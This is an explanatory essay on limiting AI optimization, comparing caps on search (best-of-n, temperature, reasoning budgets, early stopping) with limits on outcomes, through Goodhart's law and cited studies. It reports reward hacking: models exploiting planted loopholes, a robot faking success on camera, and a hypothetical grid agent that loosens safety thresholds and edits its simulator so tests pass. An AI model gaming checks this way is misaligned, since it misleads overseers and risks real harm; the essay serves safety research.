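# Limiting how hard an AI system searches versus limiting what its outputs do

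## Two ways to limit an AI system

Many AI systems work by optimization, which means they compare possible outputs or actions and favour those that score well on some measure of success. The measure is nearly always imperfect, and a system that pursues it hard enough can cause unintended harm. Engineers can limit the optimization, for instance by letting the system consider fewer options or settle for something good enough. Or they can leave the optimization unchanged and limit what its results may do, for instance by penalising side effects. A stock example in AI safety, the request to paint one car pink, shows how the two approaches differ.

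Suppose a very capable system gets one point if at least one car is pink and nothing otherwise. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains why the system would continue after painting one car, even though a second pink car earns nothing extra. The system can never be completely certain that a car is pink, and it can always use more energy and material to raise the probability slightly. A maximizer, meaning a system that always takes the option with the highest expected score, will choose a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success over one with a 0.999 chance. It will therefore turn all reachable matter into pink cars if doing so makes it very slightly more probable that at least one car is pink.

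A process limit is a restriction on how a system looks for or selects its output. Here it might let the system compare only fifty plans, or have it stop at the first plan that will probably work. Most plans for painting a car involve a spray gun and an afternoon, so a system that stops early will most likely land on one of those. ("Process supervision", which means grading the steps of a model's reasoning, is a different idea.)

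An outcome limit restricts what the chosen output is or does. The system may compare as many plans as before, but a plan loses points for changing things other than the car, or a separate check blocks it before it is carried out. The difficulty is then specifying which changes count. The owner is supposed to notice that the car is pink, so the limit shouldn't penalize that effect. But a rule that exempts all consequences of the finished job would also exempt pink paint made of self-replicating nanomachines, as the Alignment Forum's entry on *low impact* points out.

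Neither limit covers every way the request can go wrong. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a list of research problems about highly general AI systems that carry out bounded tasks, includes the case of a system that paints the cars white and relies on pink lighting, because white paint is cheaper. This plan isn't extreme, so a system that considered only fifty plans might well find it, and it wouldn't affect the rest of the world. Arbital argues for using both kinds of limit at once. A trained network may also compare plans internally, which a cap on visible candidates wouldn't limit.

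### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The one-or-zero score for pink cars is a proxy, a score that a system optimizes but that only approximates what people want. A proxy can be a count of passed software tests, a formula somebody wrote, or a second neural network that predicts how human raters would judge an answer. An optimizer is any process that pushes towards higher proxy scores, such as a program choosing among plans or a training procedure adjusting a network. Search is the part of that process that generates and compares candidates.

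Proxies fail in mundane ways too. In a comment on Yudkowsky's list, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case he had heard from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. A robot that was supposed to put a block into a slot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared on camera to be inside. As Christiano remembered it, the team added data on the robot's joint positions and the problem went away.

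The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) presents a simple model of the idea, in which a decision-maker has a true goal but can act only on a metric, and keeps only those states of the world where the metric exceeds some threshold. Selecting harder means raising the threshold.

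Two of the mechanisms matter most for limits on search. In the milder one, called regressional, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so a state with a very high score probably owes part of that score to luck. A team that drafts basketball players on height alone gets tall players, some of whom play badly. Selection still helps, but by less than the score suggests. In the extremal mechanism, hard selection reaches states where the metric and the goal are no longer related as they were before, much as a wind gauge may become unreliable in winds stronger than it was designed for. (The other mechanisms involve an intervention that breaks the causal link between metric and goal, or another party who games the metric.) *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long treatment of agents that are part of the world they act on, concludes that typical outputs avoid the extremal problem while "optimizing too hard"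 leads to atypical ones, and most process limits rely on this idea.

How much harm follows depends on the statistics of the proxy's errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses two cases. In the first, the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error. Harder selection then keeps improving the true result. If the goal and error are independent, with variances of 4 and 1, the goal accounts for about four fifths of a very high score. In the second case, the error has a heavy tail, which means that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, and large errors tend to accompany bad outcomes. Harder selection then pushes the true result towards its minimum. For one setting of the paper's formula, a true value that averages 1 without selection drops to roughly 0.01 among options scoring above 10, and to about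 a quarter of that among options scoring above 20.

Stronger selection therefore makes things worse only under some conditions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the error distribution determines whether over-optimizing is useless for the true goal or harmful to it. Designers rarely know which kind of error they have, but there is reason to worry about language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimization moves a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score.

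An agent also needs some skill to cause this harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid, with a proxy that counts outages and passed simulation tests. A clumsy agent gets its code changes rejected, but a highly competent one notices that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes reduce outages but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

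### Measuring how far optimization has gone

Limiting a system to near-ordinary behaviour requires a definition of ordinary behaviour. The base distribution provides one by giving the probability of each output before any selection or further training. For a language model, it is often the pretrained model's distribution over answers. For a planning system, it might weight each action by how likely a human would be to take it. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, such a default can mean either what one expects if nobody acts or the result of some default action, and these can differ a good deal.

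*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers to a prompt, one of which is a rare "hack" that exploits a flaw in the proxy. The first three columns of figures below come from that paper. The last two are additions that show what light optimization might do, using made-up probabilities, and what full maximization would do.

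| | True quality | Proxy score | Base distribution | Light optimization | Full maximization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.9 | 0.62 | 49% | 60% | 0% |
| Middling answer | 0.6 | 0.48 | 49% | 30% | 0% |
| Hack | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| Average proxy score | | | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Average true quality | | | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

The proxy score rises at every step to the right. True quality rises a little and then falls to well below where it started.

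The density ratio of an output is its probability after optimization divided by its probability under the base distribution. Light optimization gives the hack a density ratio of 5 (10% over 2%) and full maximization gives it 50. If no output's density ratio exceeds 5, no event, including any kind of accident, can become more than five times as likely as under the base distribution.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, condenses the whole shift into one average. With P for the optimized distribution and Q for the base distribution, it is

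$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

that is, the logarithm of the density ratio, averaged over the outputs the optimized system actually produces. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, and logarithms to base 2 give it in bits. Full maximization in the example comes to ln 50, about 3.9 nats or 5.6 bits. Light optimization comes to only 0.14 nats, although it has made the hack five times as likely. Being an average, KL divergence can stay small while one rare output becomes much more common, and if that output is the dangerous one, the average is the wrong thing to watch.

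Full maximization also measures 5.6 bits on an older scale. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) takes the fraction of outcomes, chosen without optimization, that would have ranked at least as high as the one achieved, and expresses that improbability in bits. The hack is in the top 2% by proxy score, which gives the 5.6 bits. A reader objected at the time that the number doesn't account for how many trials the optimizer needed. The objection matters for process limits because many of them restrict effort, such as the number of candidates or the time allowed, while the harm depends on how far the results have moved, and an efficient search can move them a long way with little effort.

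### What a safety guarantee has to specify

It is hard to assess a claim that some limit makes a system safe without knowing which quantity is bounded, what assumptions the bound needs, and whether it covers the average or the worst case. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design by Jessica Taylor that picks at random from the top 10% of a base distribution and whose expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution. This bound on expected cost assumes that costs are never negative, and it is reassuring only if the base distribution's own expected cost is tolerable. It covers the average rather than the worst case, so an expected cost of $1,000 could be a certain loss of $1,000 or a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion.

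Marklund and colleagues show that a sufficiently capable maximizer of a fixed proxy leads to catastrophe unless its designers have put an impractically large amount of information into the proxy. Their main theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that learning that one outcome is good gives no information about similar outcomes, which isn't true of real preferences. Marklund and colleagues also consider outcomes that come in clusters of equal value and argue that the problem largely remains, but they leave a fuller account of generalization to later work.

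Their more hopeful theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns a system that maximizes the proxy score minus a penalty for KL divergence from a harmless starting policy. For some strength of optimization and some proxy, this system does better than the starting policy. This is probably the clearest theoretical argument for process limits, but it shows only that a good setting exists, not how to find it, and the improvement is only in expectation.

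Whether an average is good enough depends on the stakes. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline an argument for an upper limit on the fraction of bad outputs from an AI system doing research inside an AI company. They say such a limit is enough only where a few decisions cannot do much damage before the developers retrain the system. An error rate of one in 10,000 means about ten errors in 100,000 decisions. A laboratory can tolerate that if each error wastes an experiment, but not if a single error could cause irreversible harm.

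*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes the stricter view that any non-zero rate of catastrophic failure should be presumed unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. It compares this standard to aircraft certification, which aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. It concedes that nobody can compute a comparable figure for AI, because the base rates are missing and nobody can list all the ways a system might fail.

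### Ten thousand plans

A simple example lets us compare the limits numerically. A system must choose one of 10,000 plans, all equally likely under the base distribution. One plan is disastrous and scores 10 points higher on the proxy than the other 9,999, which are harmless and all score the same.

A system that picks at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. A system that maximizes the proxy picks the disaster every time. Full maximization therefore makes the disaster 10,000 times as likely, a density ratio of 10,000, and its KL divergence from the base distribution is ln 10,000, about 9.2 nats or 13.3 bits.

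The example is harsher than most real problems because the harmless plans all score the same, so selection can't find a better one among them and can only make the disaster more likely. It measures how a limit affects risk, but not how much useful work is lost because of the limit. The example is lenient in another way, because the system chooses only once. A system that picked at random 10,000 separate times would have about a 63% chance of hitting the disaster at least once.

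## Capping search at run time: candidates, reasoning length and temperature

The program that surrounds a model can restrict its search by capping the number of candidates, the length of the reasoning or the number of actions, or by changing how strongly the program favours high-scoring candidates. Engineers can change all of these settings without retraining the model. A cap on candidates limits how much more likely any accident can become, however bad the proxy is, but a cap on reasoning gives no such guarantee.

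### Best-of-n

In best-of-n, the program draws n candidates from the base distribution, scores each one with the proxy and returns the highest-scoring one. With a language model, the candidates are n separate answers to the same prompt. The proxy is often a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer.

Suppose an output has probability p under the base distribution. Best-of-n can return it only if it appears among the n draws, which has probability at most n times p. So best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as a single draw does. The same bound applies to any set of outputs, such as all plans that injure someone. It holds for any proxy, even one that ranks the worst plans first.

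Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the exact distribution. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than output y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, best-of-n returns y with probability

$$F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n,$$

because every draw must score no higher than y and at least one of them must be y itself. For the output at the very top of the ranking this comes to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost exactly np as long as np is small. The n-fold bound is therefore nearly tight for rare outputs that the proxy overrates, and those are the ones to worry about.

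The disastrous plan in the ten-thousand-plan example is an output of this kind. With n = 100, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. With n = 10,000, it is about 63%, not 100%, because random draws can repeat some plans and miss others.

Picking the best of n candidates also limits the KL divergence from the base distribution to at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100 and 8.2 nats for n = 10,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound, and sometimes a very loose one, though earlier papers had often treated it as the exact value. For example, if the base distribution is a fair coin and heads scores higher, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when every output is so rare that n draws hardly ever repeat one.

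In the ten-thousand-plan example with n = 100, the true divergence is about 0.04 nats, a hundredth of the formula's value, even though the disaster has become about 100 times as likely. The divergence is so small because the harmless plans all tie and keep nearly their old probabilities.

The n-fold bound holds only if the candidates are separate draws from the base distribution. A program that evaluates 100 plans but writes each new one by improving on the best so far can search much harder than best-of-100. If each score let it discard half of the remaining plans, it could single out one plan among 10,000 with 14 evaluations.

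The bound also covers only one choice at a time. Suppose an agent uses best-of-100 for each of 1,000 decisions, and the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous action at each. The risk per decision is at most 1 in 10,000, but the risk over the whole run could be as high as about 10%.

### How quality changes as n grows

In best-of-n sampling, answer quality often rises and then falls as n grows. In a made-up case, true quality climbs steadily from 0 to 1 with an answer's rank on the proxy, except that the top 1% of answers exploit a flaw in the proxy and are worthless. The average true quality under best-of-n is then n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹.

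| Number of candidates | Chance of a worthless answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 500 | 99% | below 0.01 |

The best n here is about 10, but finding that out requires knowing about the flaw.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that true quality can change direction at most once as n grows. That leaves four possibilities: it keeps rising, rises and then falls, keeps falling, or falls and then recovers. A simple numerical search can therefore locate any turning point, but it needs true quality scores for a sample of answers, not just proxy scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a more expensive judge once to calibrate n, which works only if that judge is reliable on the strange answers that appear when n is large.

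The experiments used small reward models and treated a larger reward model's scores as the truth. Some of the small models showed the rise and fall. Others gave scores that conflicted with the larger model's so consistently that the best policy was not to select at all.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy, using two terms that both depend on n. One shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, because more draws make it more likely that a good answer is among them. The other grows with the proxy's typical error multiplied by the square root of n, because more draws also turn up more answers that the proxy misjudges.

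Huang and colleagues' algorithm draws as many candidates as the budget allows, but it accepts an answer with a probability that rises only linearly with its score. A separate parameter sets how cautious the algorithm is, so drawing more candidates cannot push the result below a fixed level. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, with 8,192 candidates per problem. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n left accuracy 5.6% below that of the unassisted language model, while the cautious algorithm raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, the cautious algorithm had no advantage, gaining 12.4% compared with 13.1% for best-of-n.

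Best-of-n looks better when methods are judged by win rate, meaning how often a method's answer beats one from the base distribution. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) proved that, by this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that draws candidates and scores them, up to a logarithmic factor. This helps explain why such a crude procedure does so well in practice. But win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a catastrophic one as the same single loss, and, as Sriraman and Block note, a few rare outputs with extreme values barely affect it. We can therefore infer little about rare disasters from their optimality result.

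Their second result is more useful for safety. Even when measured by win rate, best-of-n gets worse if n is too large, so they propose drawing N candidates and returning one at random from the top 1/M. This is in effect a quantilizer. However large N is, no output is more than M times as likely as it is under the base distribution. In the ten-thousand-plan example, drawing 10,000 candidates with M = 100 gives a 1% chance of disaster, compared with 63% for plain best-of-n.

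Another approach changes the proxy and keeps the selection rule the same. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so subtracting its prediction error from the reward model's score lowers the scores of those answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a small Llama model. BigBench-Hard is a collection of varied reasoning problems.

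| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevents most of the decline on GSM8K and roughly halves it on BigBench-Hard, although the second network was trained only on GSM8K problems. On BigBench-Hard, the best results came from ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer. The method is still best-of-n with a different proxy, so the guarantee is unchanged and an output can still become up to n times as likely. A harmful answer that looks typical also gets no penalty.

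### Temperature

Best-of-n always takes the top-scoring candidate. Softmax selection is a gentler rule that picks at random and favours higher scores. An output x with proxy score r(x) and base probability Q(x) gets a probability proportional to

$$Q(x)\,e^{r(x)/T},$$

where T is the temperature. At a very high temperature the scores hardly matter and the system follows the base distribution. As the temperature approaches zero, the system becomes a maximizer. In the ten-thousand-plan example, where the disaster scores 10 points more than everything else, softmax selection over all the plans gives the following results.

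| Temperature | Disaster's lead in points | Chance of disaster | Times the base probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.07% | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.5% | 146 |
| 1 | 10 | 69% | 6,878 |
| 2 | 20 | 69% | 6,878 |

The last row shows the effect of doubling all the scores at temperature 2. The plans keep the same ranking, so best-of-n would behave as before, but the chance of disaster rises from 1.5% back to 69%. This happens because only the ratio of score to temperature matters. A temperature therefore limits how much more likely an output can become only if the scores are confined to a fixed range. In that case, no output can become more than e^(range/T) times as likely, and halving the temperature squares this factor.

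Proxy scores often have no natural scale. A reward model trained on comparisons between answers estimates only which answer is better and by roughly what margin, and retraining it can stretch or compress all the margins. A temperature that is cautious for one version may therefore produce an aggressive system with the next. Clipping the scores to a fixed range solves this, but it treats all answers above the ceiling as equally good.

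A program can also combine the two limits by drawing n candidates and choosing among them by softmax, a method called soft best-of-n. The n-fold bound still holds at every temperature, because an output has to be drawn before it can be chosen. With n = 100 and a temperature of 2, the chance of disaster in the example is about 0.6%. If a change in the scoring scale made the temperature useless, the chance would rise only to 1%. This seems a good reason not to rely on temperature alone.

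Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the proxy correct everywhere except in the top 5% of scores, where a higher score meant a worse answer. With about 50 or more candidates, soft selection at the best temperature gave about 10% higher true quality than plain best-of-n. Finding that temperature, like choosing n, required access to the true quality.

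Language models have a different setting that is also called temperature. It sharpens or flattens the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), without using a proxy score. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own distribution, so higher and lower settings both move away from it. If one token has a probability of 1% and the only alternative has 99%, a temperature of 2 raises the rare token to about 9%. A high temperature therefore makes rare outputs more common in token sampling, whereas it keeps softmax selection close to the base distribution.

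The token temperature still matters for best-of-n because it shapes the base distribution the candidates are drawn from. At a token temperature of zero, the model should give the same answer every time, so selecting by the proxy has no effect.

### Best-of-n and soft selection in robot control

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of selection on a simulated robot arm. The arm's base policy was a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each decision, the program sampled up to 75 short action sequences, predicted the result of each in a physics simulator and scored it. Half the score was for progress on the task and half for respecting safety constraints, such as not touching a nearby human hand. The study covered 60 task cases with ten runs each.

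The researchers added errors to the scoring simulator. In one condition, its object positions were wrong, typically by about 10 centimetres in each direction. In the others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The table shows the results for 75 candidates and for no selection. "Safe completion" means the robot finished the task without breaking any constraint.

| Scoring simulator | Selection | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
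|---|---|---|---|
| None | None (one candidate) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate | Top score | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Wrong positions | Top score | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Wrong positions | Soft | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| Response too weak | Top score | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Response too weak | Soft | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Response too strong | Top score | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Response too strong | Soft | 52.2% | 7.2% |

On average, search with a faulty simulator did slightly better than no search, but it lost most of the safety benefit of an accurate simulator. Results worsened with more candidates in particular groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks near human hands, with an arm that responded too strongly in the simulator, going from 30 to 75 candidates cut safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, which weakens the evidence, although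 the pattern in the human-hand tasks persisted when they ran more repetitions.

Soft selection helped modestly in all three conditions. Each row has 600 runs, so a gap of four percentage points is only about one and a half standard errors if the runs are independent. The figures also come from a different one of the four tested temperatures in each condition, and no single temperature was best in all three. The researchers had to rescale the scores first, because scores varied nearly five times as much in the condition with wrong positions as in the other two. Without rescaling, the same temperature would have meant a much harder search in that condition.

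Khattar and colleagues also looked at a stricter rule that discards every action the simulator predicts will cause a violation and takes the best of the rest. In the condition with wrong positions, this rule chose 95 unsafe actions with 5 candidates per decision and 161 with 75. The number rose because the larger sets contained more unsafe actions that scored well and looked safe in the simulator, so a check that relies on the same simulator can't catch them.

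In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) found larger losses with reward models trained on preference comparisons. Their planner weighted 256 action sequences by softmax and executed the first action of the weighted average. On a drawer-opening task, a policy that imitated demonstrations succeeded in 10 of 10 runs. Planning at a low temperature against a reward model trained on 300 human comparisons succeeded in 0 of 20, and the robot's true return (its total reward on the real objective) was 76% lower.

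The reward model had done well in testing beforehand, agreeing with 97% of the human comparisons that the researchers had held back. But most of those comparisons were easy, and the planner has to choose among sequences that differ only slightly. Another reward model for the same task was 88% accurate in testing, yet its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true value. Accuracy on ordinary examples is therefore little help in judging how low a temperature is safe.

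Bakshi and Bose propose setting the temperature from the spread of the reward model's errors across the planner's own proposals. They estimate this spread from 100 ranked pairs. On the drawer task and a similar one, this method kept 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's return, but it held the planner back on a window-opening task where harder search would have helped. When the same person ranked the pairs and supplied the original comparisons, the estimate could also miss errors that this person shared with the reward model. In one such case, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs.

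The best-of-n results show that no particular number of candidates is safe in general. With a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 noisy actions was clearly worse than taking a single one. With 2,000 comparisons, selection helped at every number of candidates tested.

### Reasoning and step budgets

A language model also searches when it reasons. It may try several approaches in its chain of thought and drop most of them. An agent can search by acting too, such as by running a command to see what happens. Engineers can cap the number of reasoning tokens or actions.

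A step cap limits how many turns an agent takes, while a cap on reasoning length limits how much it writes. According to *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), a higher effort setting led agents on one benchmark to write more while taking about as many turns. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the agents also took more turns. A step cap would have restrained the extra effort only on SWE-bench Verified.

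Effort settings don't always cap reasoning length. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes one that works entirely through training, which penalized each token more heavily at lower effort levels. The model learned to keep its reasoning short, but this doesn't stop it from writing more on a hard problem. Guaranteeing a maximum length requires a hard limit in the surrounding program.

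Tight token budgets reduce accuracy. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) trains models to make decisions with well-calibrated confidence. A budget of 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the reasoning, and accuracy on paired test items was 52.9%, compared with 61.7% without a length penalty. But without the penalty, about a third of the reasoning traces were still unfinished at the hard limit of 4,096 tokens.

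The caps can also interfere with each other. *CLASHarness* (2026) gave computer-using agents at most 20 steps. More reasoning effort significantly helped five of ten models, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it got stuck in repetitive reasoning that used up its steps.

If less search were always safer, less reasoning should mean less misbehaviour. The evidence mostly doesn't show this. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) gave models a choice between an honest and a deceptive option, and additional reasoning consistently made them more honest. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) looked at the style of reasoning and found that patterns which save effort tend to make models behave worse. For one such pattern, which the paper calls confirmatory reasoning, the misalignment rate rose by more than it did with a control prompt in six of eight models. For Mistral-7B the increase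 was 71% against 43%. (As its title suggests, the paper is mainly about how reasoning can cause misalignment, so it is hardly an argument that more thinking always helps.)

Limiting how much an agent reasons can also lead it to search by trying actions in the outside world instead. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where agents have to work out how unfamiliar tools behave, agents with lower reasoning effort made more failed attempts, finished fewer tasks and didn't reliably use fewer tokens. Failed attempts are harmless on a benchmark, but on a live system they are real actions, some of which can't be undone.

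Some evidence also links more reasoning effort to less harm, but for reasons that aren't reassuring. *Lies We Can See* (2026) had GPT-5-mini play the impostor in a game where the impostor secretly eliminates other players. Higher effort cut its win rate from 58% to 21%. The model's plans show that it kept delaying attacks until there would be no witnesses, while the other players worked on their missions. There were only 24 matches, and the same patience might have helped it win a longer game.

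*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against relying on an effort cap. Wang and colleagues trained small language models on maths and coding tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one version, the correct answer to a maths problem appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. To see how much reasoning the models needed, they cut the chain of thought off at various points and forced the model to answer. Models that used the loophole could earn the reward after a small part of their reasoning, while models that solved the problems properly needed nearly all of theirs. In one coding version, where any program containing the word "else" passed, the smallest model stopped writing a chain of thought.

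A tight cap on reasoning would have hurt the honest models and barely affected the ones that cheated by exploiting loopholes. Wang and colleagues planted those loopholes and trained the models until they exploited them, so the result doesn't show how common easy loopholes are elsewhere. But it does show why a cap on effort can't bound harm, since the cap only rules out plans that take a lot of work to find, and a harmful plan can be easy to find.

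The same is true of best-of-n, except that there a plan's base probability measures how easy it is to find. If the disaster in the ten-thousand-plan example had a base probability of 1% instead of 0.01%, best-of-100 would return it 63% of the time. The n-fold bound would still hold, but it would be useless, since 100 times 1% is 100%. A limit on reasoning tokens gives no such bound, because a thousand tokens may contain one idea or fifty, and a model may also compare plans without writing anything down.

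Effort caps help when the harmful plan is harder to find than the harmless one. The electricity-grid agent that Marklund and colleagues imagine needs several clever steps to cause harm, so a small budget might stop it from getting that far. A designer who relies on this needs reason to think that every serious harm takes that much work, and that this will remain true when the next model reasons more efficiently.

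A step cap can guarantee a limit on total damage when something else limits the damage from each step. An agent that can take at most 20 steps and spend at most $10 in each can't spend more than $200. Without the $10 limit, the step cap wouldn't limit total spending, because a single purchase could empty the account.

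## Limiting optimization during training

Unlike a cap on candidates, training changes the model, so anything the model learns from a flawed proxy can affect every later answer. Training can also produce a network that searches internally. Engineers mostly limit optimization during training by stopping early or by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. Both methods often help, but neither has a guarantee as simple as the n-fold bound for best-of-n.

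### The rise and fall of true quality

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a proxy scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For a chat model, the proxy is usually a reward model. For maths and programming, it is often an automatic check, such as a set of software tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* counts these checks as imperfect proxies too, because they reward a correct final answer however the model reached it.

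At first the proxy score and true quality tend to rise together. If training continues, the proxy score often keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Human judgements would have been expensive to collect at every stage, so they used the scores of one large "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its scores and then optimized language models against these.

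A simple curve fitted the results. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, reinforcement learning changes the gold score by roughly

$$d\,(a - b\ln d),$$

where a and b depend on the reward model. This peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then declines. The decline was gentler for larger reward models and for those trained on more data.

Later researchers studied how general this pattern is and what causes it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for it in small simulated environments, such as grids in which an agent walks to a goal. They made proxies of varying accuracy by blending the true reward with a random reward in different proportions. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments, so the effect is common but far from universal.

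Geometry can explain why training on a proxy may first raise the true reward and then lower it. We can describe an agent's policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so each possible policy is a point in space. These points form a solid with flat faces, because an agent can't take an action more than 100% of the time. Training first moves the agent in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which also raises the true reward if the proxy is even roughly right. When the agent reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and move along that face. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward, and each further turn brings the same risk.

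### Stopping early

This picture leads to a stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues write the proxy and the true reward as vectors and measure the proxy's error as the angle between them, ignoring any parts of the rewards that can't affect which policy is better. A designer who believes this angle is at most θ should stop at the first step for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1})-J(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin\theta\,\lVert R\rVert.$$

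Here J is the expected proxy reward of a policy, η is its list of action frequencies, and R is the proxy's reward vector. The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour. Early in training, nearly all of the change raises the proxy reward, so this ratio is close to its maximum, ‖R‖. It shrinks as the agent moves along one face after another. With θ at 30 degrees, training stops once the ratio falls below half its maximum. With a perfect proxy, θ is zero and training continues until the proxy reward can't increase.

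The sine appears because the true reward could point up to θ away from the proxy in any direction. A change in behaviour is certain to raise the true reward only if the angle between the change and the proxy, plus θ, is below 90 degrees. The formula tests this condition, so the rule guarantees that true reward never declines during training, provided the true reward is within θ of the proxy.

In the experiments, the rule prevented the decline every time. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. This loss follows from how cautious the rule is, though Karwowski and colleagues call it surprising. At the stopping point, further training would lower the true reward if it lay in one of its possible directions, but the agent would have improved under most of the others. About four fifths of the experiments showed no decline even without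 the rule, so it often loses reward to avoid a problem that wouldn't have occurred. That may be acceptable where a decline would be very harmful.

If the true angle is larger than θ, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. The guarantee depends less on the training algorithm. If an algorithm's gains don't shrink steadily, it may stop at a poor point, but it still avoids the decline. Applying the rule to a large language model would be hard because somebody would have to estimate how often the model takes each action in each situation. Even in the small environments, the researchers had to approximate the ideal path of training.

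A more practical approach is to watch for signs of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the proxy to score well without doing the task as intended. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to compress each answer into a short internal summary that keeps only what helps predict human preferences. They found that the summaries of answers that exploit the reward model are far from those of answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. Their detector uses a statistical test to flag each new answer that is more unusual than 99% of ordinary answers would be. Engineers can stop training when the share of flagged answers climbs.

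Harmless answers should trigger this test about 1% of the time, so only a higher rate is evidence of hacking. Miao and colleagues observed the pattern in four language models and 15 datasets, which is fairly broad support. But they used GPT-4 to decide which answers were hacks, so the evidence covers only hacks that GPT-4 can recognize. The summaries also come from the reward model itself, so if that model learned nothing about some kind of harm, the detector could miss answers that cause it.

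Any stopping rule needs evidence of quality other than the proxy score. The proxy score keeps rising after true quality peaks, so its curve alone can't show where the peak was. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because they had the gold model. Karwowski and colleagues' rule needs an estimate of the angle, which might come from expert judgement on a sample of behaviour. In practice, engineers could pause training regularly and have people, or a separate, more expensive judge, grade some answers.

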